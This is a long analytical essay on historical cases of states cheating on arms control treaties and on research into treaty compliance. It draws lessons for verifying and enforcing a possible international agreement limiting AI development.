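*Sowing the Wind*, an article by the historian Ian Johnson in War on the Rocks, describes how the German army moved much of the forbidden work to Soviet Russia. General Hans von Seeckt, who commanded the army from 1920 to 1926, paid for the projects partly out of "black funds" hidden from his own government. He first planned for German companies to produce weapons in Soviet factories, but most of those ventures failed. Four secret bases for flying, tank warfare and chemical weapons were more useful. Nearly 1,000 German airmen, mechanics and engineers passed through the flying school at Lipetsk, and at least six of Germany's seven aircraft makers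 built prototypes for testing there. Krupp, Daimler and M.A.N. sent engineers to test tanks at Kazan.

The arrangement stayed out of the newspapers for about five years. In December 1926 the owner of the aircraft maker Junkers, which had lost a lot of money in Russia, leaked details to members of the German parliament. The Manchester Guardian published the story, and the government fell. A month later the Allied inspectors reported that Germany "has never had the intention of disarming".

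The Allies did almost nothing about it, and the school at Lipetsk expanded. Johnson's *The Road to Worldwide Conflagration* attributes their inaction to the collapse of the wartime alliance. The US Senate had rejected the treaty, Italy had lost interest in upholding it, and in the early 1920s British officers were reluctantly planning for a possible war against France. France was more willing to act but couldn't do so alone.

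Secret work gave Germany a head start. By 1933 its companies had designs tested and ready for mass production, including forerunners of most of the tanks it used in the Second World War. The secret programme was small and saved money, and foreign governments later underestimated German technology because they hadn't seen it develop. Johnson concludes that Hitler couldn't have launched his wars without this work. That may go too far, because the secret work did not by itself produce a large army. It shortened the increasingly open rearmament that followed between 1933 and 1939.

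Dodge and Hochberg are right that the failure lay in enforcement. The case fits less well with their expectation that democracies will comply while autocracies cheat, because Germany was a parliamentary republic until 1933, with newspapers and opposition parties. Parliament brought down a government over the scandal and still failed to stop the army. Versailles is also an imperfect guide to an AI treaty, since the victors imposed it on a country that had little wish to keep it.

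### Rockets and gas cylinders

The Treaty of Versailles restricted heavy guns but not rockets, which its drafters hadn't imagined as a serious weapon, according to EBSCO's *German V-1 and V-2 Weapons Are Deployed*. German artillery officers noticed the gap, which let the army develop long-range rockets without violating the treaty. In the early 1930s the army hired the engineer Wernher von Braun to develop them, and the work eventually produced the V-2, the first ballistic missile used in war.

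British intelligence began receiving hints of a German rocket programme in 1939, but in the summer of 1944 experts in London were still arguing over whether the warhead weighed one ton or ten. The first V-2s hit the London area that September.

Hunt finds in *Lost In Space* that the V-2 had no appreciable effect on the outcome of the war. Only about half the rockets fell within a box of some 200 square miles, and between 15,000 and 25,000 slave workers died at the camp and factory complex where they were built. The gap in the treaty explains only why the army first became interested in rockets, since Hitler had openly repudiated the limits on German arms years before the V-2 flew.

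Germany had exploited a similar loophole in 1915. An 1899 declaration banned projectiles that spread poison gas, so the German army released gas from cylinders on the ground at Ypres. CNAS judges that this technically complied with the declaration but plainly violated its spirit. Britain and France soon used gas themselves, and Germany lost any advantage the loophole had given it.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

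In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit the total tonnage of their battleships and aircraft carriers. They limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and guns of no more than eight inches, but did not limit how many cruisers a country could build. The 1930 London treaty added that limit for the three largest navies.

Navies responded by building cruisers up to the 10,000-ton limit, and some went over. Japan's Myōkō class exceeded it by roughly a tenth and Italy's Zara class by more. Japan also built the Mogami class as light cruisers with six-inch guns, but designed the mountings so that eight-inch guns could replace them, and made the change once the limits had lapsed. The United States also stretched the rules, relying on a clause about adding protection to existing ships to complete two carriers, *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, above the 33,000-ton limit.

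Foreign navies suspected some of these excesses but learned the full figures only after the Second World War. The extra tonnage made the ships somewhat better. But Japan also packed too many weapons into small hulls. As a result, a torpedo boat capsized in 1934, a typhoon damaged much of a fleet in 1935, and the navy had to rebuild or strengthen many vessels.

Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty, but the treaty required two years' warning, so the limits applied until the end of 1936. Japan secretly designed the giant battleship *Yamato* during that period and started building it in November 1937. These dates are evidence against R Street's complaint that Japan left the treaty and built freely while the others were still adjusting.

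Britain, France and the United States had time to respond. In 1936 they signed a new treaty with an "escalator clause", which would raise their limits if Japan stayed out. The United States had not built up to the strength the old treaty permitted, so the treaty was not what had kept its fleet small. Congress authorised building up to that limit only in March 1934. In 1940 it approved an expansion of about 70 per cent.

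The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan 60 per cent of American battleship tonnage. In 1941 Japan's navy estimated that it had about 70 per cent of American strength overall, and expected the figure to fall to about 50 per cent in 1943 and 30 per cent in 1944. Leaving the treaty gave Japan a better ratio for a few years and then a far worse one than the treaty had guaranteed. Katō Tomosaburō, the admiral who accepted the treaty for Japan, had understood at the time that his country couldn't win a building race against American industry. Some in Tokyo later cited the shrinking ratio as a reason to go to war quickly.

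The treaty more plausibly helped Japan while it lasted. It barred the United States from strengthening its bases in Guam and the Philippines, which made it harder for American ships to fight near Japan. But the treaty was only part of the reason the bases stayed weak, because Congress refused money for Guam's harbour in 1939, when the treaty no longer prevented the work.

### Soviet biological weapons

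The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it does not provide for inspections. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet government signed the convention and then greatly enlarged its programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. The whole programme employed 50,000 people or more at its height, by common estimates. Its scientists worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, and a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could make hundreds of tonnes of anthrax in wartime.

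In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected the truth, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that explanation plausible. Firm evidence came only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed an institute in the Soviet biological weapons programme, defected to Britain. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992, 17 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect.

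Britain and the United States confronted Mikhail Gorbachev in private, partly because they didn't want to weaken him. A 1992 agreement with Russia on visits to suspect sites broke down within a few years, and Russia's military laboratories stayed closed to visitors. The American government says Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies. This is the sceptics' strongest example of successful concealment.

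The Soviet Union's gains are much harder to identify. R Street says that a party that defects "gains a distinct edge". Soviet scientists certainly learned a great deal about the banned weapons, as Dodge and Hochberg would expect. But a weapon that nobody knows about can't deter anyone, and the Soviet Union already had thousands of nuclear warheads. The programme won it no wars or concessions. It might have given the Soviet Union an advantage in a large war, because most Western countries had stopped vaccinating against smallpox. The programme's military value is therefore better described as untested than as nil.

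Some of the people who ran the Soviet biological weapons programme thought the United States had one too. President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969, but Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who later emigrated to the United States, recalled that until he toured American sites in December 1991, he believed it had continued in secret. His career depended on the Soviet programme, which gave him a motive to believe this. American deception may also have encouraged the belief. During the Cold War the FBI used a double agent to pass the Soviet Union false material about American nerve gas research and, according to some later accounts, about biological weapons. If Soviet officials really thought the United States was cheating, their choice fits the assurance game, in which a state builds if it expects its rival to build. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections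 that could have shown them they were wrong.

American compliance was better but imperfect. In 1975 a Senate committee disclosed that the CIA had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin after Nixon ordered such stocks destroyed. In 2001 newspapers revealed secret defensive projects that included building a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, which some former officials thought the convention forbade. The same year the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol. Wan and colleagues blame the major powers for blocking it and fear the same outcome for military AI, with governments judging their own conduct.

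R Street also lists South Africa and Iraq as secret violators. South Africa belonged to the convention while it ran its programme in the 1980s. Iraq had signed it but didn't ratify it until 1991, after the Gulf War, so it is a weaker example.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

Defending a country against missiles requires very large radars, which take years to build. The ABM Treaty of 1972 therefore required the United States and the Soviet Union to place new early-warning radars on the edges of their territory, facing outwards, because a radar in the interior could help guide a banned missile defence.

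The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. The Soviet Union built one near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and facing across Soviet territory, and said it was for tracking objects in space. American satellites found it in 1983, a few years after work began. In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that it violated the treaty, and the Soviet government took it down.

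The radar had never operated. It would have closed a gap in Soviet warning of an attack more cheaply than stations in the far north. The Soviet Union tried to hide the radar's purpose, although the structure itself was in plain view. Instead, it became the Reagan administration's favourite example of Soviet cheating, and the United States said it would sign no new treaty on strategic weapons until the problem was solved. This is the clearest loss for a cheating state among these cases.

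Moscow had complaints too. The United States was installing modern radars outside American territory, in Greenland and Britain, and defended this as an upgrade of existing stations. In 1985 the Reagan administration also announced a new reading of the treaty that would have allowed far more testing of space-based defences. Senators and allied governments objected, and in practice the administration kept its tests within the older reading. The new reading came 13 years after the treaty was signed, which is a reason to doubt that it was sincere.

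### Russia's 9M729 missile

The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, but not similar missiles launched from ships or aircraft. Because engineers often test these sea- and air-launched missiles on land, the treaty allowed states to fire them from a fixed launcher used only for tests.

According to American intelligence, Russia used this provision to develop a forbidden missile. It first fired the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to distances well over 500 kilometres, which would have been legal for a missile meant for ships. It then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher to distances below 500 kilometres. Each test looked permissible, but together they gave Russia a mobile, long-range, ground-launched missile. Building this missile violated the treaty, though the way Russia tested it was closer to circumvention. Russia denies this and says the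 missile flies no further than 480 kilometres.

According to CNAS, the forbidden tests were discovered in 2012, two years before Washington publicly accused Russia. By the time the United States left the treaty in 2019, Russia had reportedly deployed four battalions armed with the missile. In October 2025, Ukraine's foreign minister said Russia was firing it at Ukrainian targets.

Russia therefore got a usable weapon, but it could already fire missiles over similar distances from ships and aircraft. The new truck-mounted launchers added only modestly to that ability, by being cheaper and easier to hide. Russia also gained by cheating on the treaty instead of leaving it. Its officials had complained since 2007 that the treaty bound Russia and not China, but an open withdrawal would have freed the United States at once and left Russia with the blame. Instead, the United States stayed bound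 for years and then took some of the blame for ending the treaty.

American conduct was also questionable. Russia had long objected to the launchers at an American missile defence base in Romania, saying that they could also fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. The United States denied this, saying that it had neither equipped nor tested them to do so. Sixteen days after leaving the treaty, it tested a ground-launched Tomahawk from a launcher of the same family. In 2024 it sent the Philippines launchers for missiles that the treaty had banned, and from there such missiles could reach China. Russia's violation thus helped the United States get out of a limit that it had also come to dislike.

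### Novichok and the chemical lists

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans every toxic chemical that a state makes or keeps for use as a weapon. Its annex lists chemicals that states must declare and open to inspection. An unlisted chemical is still illegal as a weapon, but inspectors are much less likely to find it.

Soviet chemists began developing the nerve agents known as Novichok in the 1970s, but the Chemical Weapons Convention's original lists of controlled chemicals did not include them. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the programme, described it in the Russian press in 1992, before governments signed the convention, and was imprisoned for a time. Western governments said little in public. In a 2009 cable that was later leaked, the US government told its diplomats to avoid discussing a book in which Mirzayanov had published the formulas, presumably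 to avoid drawing attention to them.

In September 2017 international inspectors confirmed that Russia had destroyed all the chemical weapons it had declared, nearly 40,000 tonnes. Less than six months later someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, with the nerve agent Novichok in the English city of Salisbury. Skripal survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, later died after handling a discarded perfume bottle that held the poison. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence. In 2020 the opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill from a similar agent in Russia. The Russian government denied responsibility for both attacks.

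More than 20 countries expelled Russian diplomats over the Salisbury poisoning, and in 2019 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention added Novichok agents to its lists of controlled chemicals. If Russia kept the poison in order to kill opponents without being blamed, it failed at Salisbury, where the target survived and Russia was blamed. The hidden agents gave no army an advantage. Destroying the declared stockpile still removed a far larger danger than the hidden agents posed, which is one reason not to call the convention a failure.

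### Submarine warfare by Britain and the United States

Before the First World War, the law of the sea required a warship to warn a merchant ship before sinking it and to ensure the crew's safety. Britain began arming its merchant ships in 1913. Winston Churchill, then in charge of the navy, told Parliament that the guns were purely defensive, and the British ambassador assured Washington that the ships would never fire first. The ships' actual instructions allowed them to treat any approaching submarine as hostile. In January 1916 the United States protested that such guns looked like offensive weapons. Britain kept arming ships while claiming they were civilian, and a submarine that surfaced to give a warning risked being destroyed.

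A democratic government told its parliament one thing and its captains another. This didn't breach an arms treaty, but sceptics ascribe this sort of conduct to autocracies. CNAS thinks Britain was partly to blame for its submarine problem.

The rule later became treaty law in agreements of 1930 and 1936, which the United States accepted. Hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the US Navy openly broke the rule by ordering "unrestricted air and submarine warfare" against Japan. American officers could argue that Japan had attacked first and that its merchant ships served its war effort, but the Navy gave the order before seeing how those ships would behave. American submarines sank more than half of the merchant tonnage that Japan lost, and helped deprive its industry of oil and raw materials.

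Breaking the submarine rules probably brought more benefit than any other departure from an agreed limit described here, and neither side was punished for it. When the Nuremberg tribunal sentenced the German admiral Karl Dönitz in 1946, it did not base his sentence on his breaches of those rules, partly because the American navy had fought the same way in the Pacific.

Withdrawing from a treaty under its own terms, as the United States did with the ABM and INF treaties, isn't cheating. The same applies to the first Trump administration's withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed surveillance flights (Congressional Research Service, 2023).

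### Treaties that states have largely kept

A list of violations can't show how common violations are. CNAS offers a wider sample, a review of attempts to limit weapons from ancient India to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. It rates 44 of them:

| CNAS rating | Number of attempts |
|---|---|
| Successful, or largely so | 25 |
| Worked for a time, in part, or only in spirit | 10 |
| Failed | 6 |
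| Outcome unknown | 3 |

The successes include agreements on weapons that governments badly wanted, such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the series of treaties limiting American and Soviet strategic missiles. New START, the last of these, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Albertson (2026), in *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn’t*, calls it largely effective. Both countries reached the limits on time in 2018, and inspectors made more than 300 visits. But Russia complained about how the United States had converted some bombers and submarines, then refused to let inspections resume in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired in February 2026.

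The CNAS ratings measure whether a limit restrained states in general, not whether anyone cheated. CNAS counts the Biological Weapons Convention as generally successful "with some exceptions", but one of those exceptions was the largest biological weapons programme in history. Several other successes, such as the bans on weapons on the moon and in Antarctica, required governments to give up little. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, say that limits mostly succeed on weapons that aren't especially valuable. A leading state would probably consider advanced AI especially valuable.

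Wan and colleagues drew their 128 agreements from a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. The database records what the agreements provide for but not whether the parties complied, so it can't settle whether cheating benefited the states that did it. It does show that the number of new agreements with independent verification fell from 17 in the 1990s to none in the 2000s.

Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Sealed*, used the data to study why some states sign agreements but never ratify them. Neither the number of verification measures nor the presence of rules for settling disputes made a statistically significant difference. If anything, agreements with more verification had slightly fewer states that stopped at signing. This does not support the idea that thorough checks deter states from joining, but the study did not measure what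 states do after they ratify. Statistical studies of compliance have to account for the fact that states choose which treaties to join.

### The cases nobody hears about

All these lists leave out cheating that nobody detected, because the treaty then looks like a success. They also leave out treaties that states quietly kept for decades, because few people write about them.

A hypothetical example shows how the two omissions interact. Suppose that states have accepted 100 limits and secretly broken 20 of them, and that half of the violations are discovered. The other 90 limits look intact. If historians write about all ten known violations but only one in five of the limits that look intact, they will cover ten violations and 18 apparent successes. A reader would conclude that states cheat in 36 per cent of cases, when the true figure is 20 per cent, despite knowing of only half the violations.

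The sceptics' examples therefore probably make cheating look more common than it is, while the count of known violations understates it. The record is most misleading for treaties without oversight, where the absence of known violations may only mean that nobody looked. If Pasechnik had not defected, the biological weapons convention might have been considered one of the Cold War's great successes for several more years.

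The missing cases may also make cheating look less rewarding than it is, because a violation that stays hidden provokes no response. But a secret weapon that changed the result of a war or crisis would be hard to overlook afterwards, so the violations that remain unknown are more likely to have served as insurance that a government never used.

### When cheating paid

| Case | Time before others knew | What the state gained | What followed |
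|---|---|---|---|
| Germany's secret bases | About five years | Trained crews and tested designs | Almost no response until Germany was strong |
| Oversized cruisers | Suspicions early, full figures after the war | Slightly better ships | No penalty; Japan had costly repairs |
| Soviet biological weapons | About 14 years for firm evidence | Knowledge and large stocks, never tested in war | Private pressure, then a partial admission |
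| Krasnoyarsk radar | A few years | Nothing | Six years of accusations, then demolition |
| 9M729 missile | Roughly four years from the first tests | A usable missile, and a rival that stayed bound | The treaty ended and freed both sides |
| Novichok | Known before the treaty | A poison for assassins | Expulsions, sanctions and new lists |
| American submarine warfare | Immediately known | Destruction of much of Japan's shipping | No penalty |

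Cheating served Germany well for about 15 years, but it also helped make possible the war that Hitler started, which ruined the country. Russia gained something from the 9M729 missile. The Soviet Union lost by building the Krasnoyarsk radar and got no visible benefit from its vast biological weapons programme. None of the secret violations gave a state a lasting advantage over its main rivals, though this conclusion is tentative because it can't account for undetected cases.

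Detection mattered less than sceptics and supporters of treaties usually assume. Other governments knew of Germany's bases, the Siberian radar and the 9M729 missile while they could still have limited the damage. They succeeded only with the radar, when the Soviet Union wanted new agreements that Washington could withhold. Germany in the 1920s faced a divided coalition, and Russia after 2014 hoped for little more from the United States.

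The victim's ability to retaliate in kind also mattered. CNAS notes that Germany bombed Polish cities immediately in 1939, when Poland could manage only one air raid in return, but at first refrained from bombing British cities. American submarines could cut off Japan's imports, while Japan had no comparable way to threaten the United States. A state far ahead of its rival, whether or not it is a democracy, has more to gain from breaking a limit than one whose rival can quickly do the same.

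All the secret violations whose discovery can be dated took years to discover, whereas McGuire measures the American lead in AI in months. If a forbidden AI system could give a country a decisive advantage within a year, its rivals would have to discover the work far sooner than governments discovered any of these programmes. If the country first had to turn the system into weapons and industry, as Germany had to with its prototypes, its rivals would have more time, but they would still have to agree on a response.

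## Do treaties change what states do, and do they bind democracies more?

Case histories of cheating can't show what states would have done without a treaty. In the early 1990s two American lawyers, Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, argued that states keep most of their treaties with little threat of punishment. They blamed most failures to comply on vague wording, a lack of money or staff, and social or economic changes beyond governments' control. They recommended better ways to settle disputes, technical and financial help, and above all openness about what each state is doing.

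If they are right, much of what looks like exploitation is confusion, and an AI agreement would need advisers more than sanctions. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, agreed that states generally comply well with treaties but thought this might only show that treaties require little.

### Depth and enforcement

High compliance with treaties does not by itself show that they change what states do, because governments choose which treaties to negotiate and seldom spend years on one they expect to break. Downs and colleagues illustrate the problem with a school board member whose district has cut orchestra rehearsals by 75 per cent. She counts the mistakes at 15 concerts there and at 15 in a district that has made no cuts. Orchestras in both districts make few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are useless, but her own orchestras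 may have switched to easier music.

The important measure of a treaty is its depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would otherwise have done. Suppose Arden would train five very large AI models next year without any agreement. Arden would comply perfectly with a limit of six, but that limit would have no depth. A limit of two would be much deeper because Arden would have to give up three models.

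Deeper treaties are also harder to enforce. In a model by Downs and colleagues, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to cut them. A threat to suspend the deal for two periods is enough to deter cheating on a 5 per cent cut. As the cut gets larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of cooperating, and even the threat of permanent suspension can't deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions.

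Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, looked for the same pattern in 50 environmental agreements that the United States had signed. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or only non-binding arbitration, ten named a specific penalty or procedure, and five were too vague to classify. Downs and two colleagues scored each agreement for depth and for strength of enforcement. Deeper agreements tended to have stronger enforcement, with a correlation of 0.74 between the scores (0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one).

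Downs calls the measure of depth crude. It compares what states did when an agreement was signed with what they did later, so it includes changes that might have happened without the agreement. The correlation also can't show that enforcement caused the changes, since governments that already planned to change may have been more willing to accept penalties. But it does suggest that governments want enforcement when they ask a lot of each other. The rarity of actual punishment doesn't prove them wrong, since states may comply because they expect to be punished if they don't.

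Downs also doubts that vague wording and lack of capacity are as accidental as they look. Negotiators may leave a term vague because they couldn't agree on it, and a government can later use the vagueness to excuse a violation. A government can also choose to understaff the office that is supposed to carry out a treaty. If that government is then sent money, others might learn that non-compliance is rewarded.

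### The states that sign

States choose which treaties to join, which makes it hard to compare members with non-members. In a hypothetical world of 100 states, a treaty banning a weapon has no effect on any state's behaviour. Over ten years, a state with little interest in the weapon has a 1 per cent chance of starting a programme, and a state that wants it has a 40 per cent chance.

| | Little interest | Want the weapon | Expected share that start a programme |
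|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 65 | 5 | 3.8% |
| Non-members | 5 | 25 | 33.5% |

Non-members are almost nine times as likely to start a programme, although the treaty has changed nothing.

The best-known argument over this problem concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty, under which a government can promise not to restrict ordinary payments abroad, such as an importer's payment to a foreign supplier. The promise is voluntary and permanent, and the IMF publishes data on restrictions. Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, studied 133 countries between 1967 and 1997. Countries that had made the promise restricted payments in about 26 per cent of the years observed, and the others in about 76 per cent. After allowing for economic conditions, Simmons estimated that the promise itself made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely.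 She argued that governments complied to keep a good name with investors.

The IMF, however, usually urged countries to make the promise only after they had removed most of their restrictions. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, von Stein (2005) found that the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent in roughly the four years before they signed. When her statistical model also allowed for unmeasured differences, such as a government's enthusiasm for open markets, the promise made restrictions 13 percentage points less likely in the first year after a country had lifted them, and made almost no difference after that. On this account, the treaty mostly identified governments that already meant to comply.

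Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can attract states already willing to comply and still constrain them when compliance becomes inconvenient. They traced most of the gap between the two estimates to other modelling choices, especially how each study handled the time since a country's last restriction. They also paired new signatories with non-signatories that had used restrictions equally often over four years and were similar in wealth, trade and politics. They could match between 42 and 47 of the 66 new signatories. Signing reduced the chance of restrictions in the following year by 24 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4 to 43.

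Matching can't remove differences that nobody has measured, which was von Stein's original concern. The interval is also very wide. Still, both sides find some effect soon after a country opens up, though they disagree about its size and whether it lasts.

### Nuclear weapons programmes

The Non-Proliferation Treaty presents the same problem with higher stakes. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu counted 13 statistical studies, of which six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes their own test, published in 2016. They estimated how likely each country was to join in a given year, then compared members with otherwise similar non-members. Non-members had a 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, and members a 1.14 per cent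 chance. At those rates, about half of the non-members would start a programme within ten years, compared with 11 per cent of the members.

A government that wants nuclear weapons has good reason to hide it, so no model can fully measure how much it wants them. Historians also disagree about when some secret programmes began, and there are few cases to study. CSIS says the treaty's effect may be impossible to identify, but notes that a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse the result. The treaty probably did reduce the number of programmes, though by less than the nearly sixfold difference suggests.

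One way the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty could change what states do is by binding governments that never chose it. A leader who comes to power wanting nuclear weapons may inherit membership from a predecessor, and expelling the inspectors would reveal the plan to countries able to stop it. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* counts more than 190 members and only one withdrawal, by North Korea. But Fuhrmann and Lupu's test predates June 2025, when Israel and the United States attacked Iran, a member, to keep it from getting nuclear weapons. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, describes the treaty as already under stress.

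### Democracies and the rule of law

In 1996 the political scientist Kurt Taylor Gaubatz argued that democracies are unusually good at keeping commitments, and found that alliances between them last longer than other alliances. In *Treaty Compliance and Violation*, Simmons (2010) reviews why democracies might keep their commitments better. Many citizens of a democracy have an interest in predictable relations with other countries, and governments that accept constitutional limits at home may find legal limits abroad more natural. In survey experiments by Michael Tomz, people were more likely to oppose a policy when told that it broke international law. Simmons warns that such opinions don't easily turn into electoral pressure.

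Simmons tested this idea directly with the IMF data. Among countries that had made the Article VIII promise, she found that democracy made almost no difference to compliance once she allowed for other factors, but the rule of law made a large difference. A country well above average on a six-point rule-of-law scale was 45 percentage points less likely to break the promise than one well below average. The scale came from a firm that rates political risk for investors, so it may partly measure a country's general reputation.

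Some rich democracies broke the promise too. Britain had restrictions in five of its 31 years of commitment, France in four and Italy in eight. The United States, Canada and Germany had none, and neither did Saudi Arabia or Qatar. Some of these restrictions may have been lawful, because the IMF can approve them temporarily.

War is a harder test of treaties. Benjamin Valentino and colleagues, whose work Simmons also reviews, found that ratifying the laws of war had no effect on whether states deliberately killed civilians in conflicts between 1900 and 2003. James Morrow looked at eight subjects covered by the laws of war, including chemical weapons and the treatment of prisoners, and found that states tended to break the rules when their enemy did, most of all when both had ratified the treaty. Morrow's finding counts against Dodge and Hochberg's picture of a law-abiding state that keeps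 complying while its rival cheats, though Simmons's summary doesn't separate democracies from other states here.

Between 2002 and 2006, the United States pressed other governments to promise never to surrender Americans to the International Criminal Court, including by threatening to withdraw military aid. That promise conflicted with the treaty obligations of the court's members. According to Simmons, Judith Kelley found that members with a strong rule of law were the most likely to refuse. Estonia and Costa Rica refused, while Botswana gave in.

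American courts also do less to enforce treaties than Dodge and Hochberg suppose. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had failed to tell dozens of Mexican prisoners on death row of their treaty right to contact their consulate, and that it had to review their cases. President George W. Bush told the states to comply. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that neither the ruling nor the president's order bound Texas unless Congress passed a law. Texas executed one of the prisoners, José Medellín, that August.

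Elected governments can also abandon a commitment openly, as the United States did with the ABM and INF treaties. In 2020 a British minister told Parliament that a government bill would break a recent treaty with the European Union in a "specific and limited way". The government dropped the clauses that would have done so after the House of Lords voted against them and Britain reached a deal with the EU, so British institutions did restrain the government. More recently, Vladimir Putin proposed that Russia and the United States keep to New START's central limits for a year after the treaty expired. Donald Trump declined, according to the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START*. Russia's record is hardly better. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences (2023) lists as setbacks Russia's suspension of New START and its decision to revoke its ratification of the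 nuclear test-ban treaty, which the United States has never ratified.

### China's record

No single figure can summarise how well China keeps its treaties. Simmons (1998) points out in *Compliance with International Agreements* that researchers can't calculate a compliance rate without knowing how many opportunities a state had to comply. The evidence also differs by field.

In its annual reports, the US government calls China's compliance with World Trade Organization (WTO) rules poor, citing subsidies and pressure on foreign firms to hand over technology. But when China has lost a WTO case, it has usually changed the measure at issue. In 2015, for example, it ended its export quotas on rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics. Both can be true if China obeys rulings while pursuing the same industrial policy by other means, which would be a form of circumvention. States in general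 are thought to comply with about 90 per cent of WTO panel decisions, but Simmons says scholars know surprisingly little about compliance with trade law as a whole. The WTO's appeals body stopped working in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. Governments that lose a case can still appeal, though the body cannot hear the appeal, and the United States has done so.

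Critics of China have more evidence in arms control. In 1995, three years after China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a Chinese state company sold Pakistan about 5,000 magnets for uranium centrifuges at a site with no international inspectors. The next year, China promised not to help such sites. American officials also accuse China of a secret nuclear test in 2020, according to the Arms Control Association, which China denies carrying out. China has signed but not ratified the test-ban treaty, which has never entered into force.

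An environmental case fits the Chayes explanation better. From about 2013, factories in eastern China illegally released large amounts of CFC-11, a gas that damages the ozone layer and that countries had agreed to stop producing. Scientists traced the gas with the help of monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan. The Chinese government cracked down on the producers, and emissions had fallen sharply by 2019. The government seems to have failed to control private firms, and outside measurements helped correct the failure.

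China has been least willing to comply where territory or political control is at stake. In 2016 it rejected an international tribunal's ruling against its claims in the South China Sea. Britain says the national security law China imposed on Hong Kong in 2020 breached the two countries' 1984 treaty on the territory, but China denies this. The United States similarly rejected a 1986 World Court judgment that it had unlawfully used force against Nicaragua. These cases are not a representative sample, but they suggest that being a great power may explain as much of China's conduct as being an autocracy.

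### What carries over to AI

The IMF and nuclear studies describe averages over many countries, most of them much weaker than the United States or China. Investors can punish a government that restricts payments, and powerful states can threaten one that seeks nuclear weapons. No outsider has that kind of power over Washington or Beijing, so each would have to enforce an AI agreement against the other. Both studies also concern commitments that outsiders could at least partly monitor, so they provide little evidence about a promise to limit secret military software.

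Some findings on why commitments fail may carry over better to AI. Kaplow (2014) argues that a treaty's track record influences states more when what they gain depends on whether others comply. In the nuclear case, Kaplow's later book, *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022), found that members were more likely to comply when there had been few violations, and that widespread cheating encouraged more. In an AI race, each state's gains depend heavily on what the others do, so one exposed violation could damage an AI treaty more than it would damage an agreement on payments.

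Ashley Leeds and Burcu Savun found, according to Simmons, that about 34 per cent of alliance treaties over two centuries ended when a party broke them for its own advantage. Such a breach was more than twice as likely after a large change in the parties' relative power, political institutions or other alliances. If AI shifts the balance of power within months, an AI agreement could come under similar strain soon after governments sign it.

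Whether the United States would be more tightly bound than China depends on who does the restricted work. Courts and whistle-blowers could hold American companies to a limit on training. A classified government project would face far fewer of these checks. The secret American biological projects revealed in 2001 show that officials can interpret a treaty loosely when few people are watching. Dodge and Hochberg's fear is therefore much more convincing for limits on private laboratories than for limits on military AI.

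## Who gains from the AI rules each state proposes?

Whoever drafts a treaty can decide what to leave out. States as well as campaigners can be norm entrepreneurs, and military AI has attracted many of them. By September 2024 the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) had counted at least seven international initiatives on military AI. CIGI says governments promote norms out of moral conviction, to keep an advantage or to preserve stability. Diplomats rarely mention the wish for advantage, so their speeches are a poor guide to their motives.

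The terms of a proposal are better evidence of who gains from it. The relevant questions are what it forbids, who already has or wants the forbidden capability, and whether other states could check compliance. It also matters who would write later definitions and amendments, because these give a vague agreement most of its meaning.

### Two proposals for space

In February 2008 Russia and China presented a draft treaty on space weapons at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, and revised it in 2014. It would forbid states to place weapons in orbit or use force against satellites, but would still let them build and test ground-launched missiles that can destroy satellites. China had tested such a missile 13 months before the first draft, destroying one of its own weather satellites and leaving more than 3,000 pieces of debris large enough to track.

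The omission suited both sponsors. The American armed forces depend heavily on satellites, and the United States has long been interested in putting missile interceptors in orbit, as Trump's 2025 "Golden Dome" missile defence plan proposes. The treaty would ban the interceptors but allow the ground-launched missiles. A state could keep those missiles ready for years without breaking the treaty, then use them within minutes of deciding to fight.

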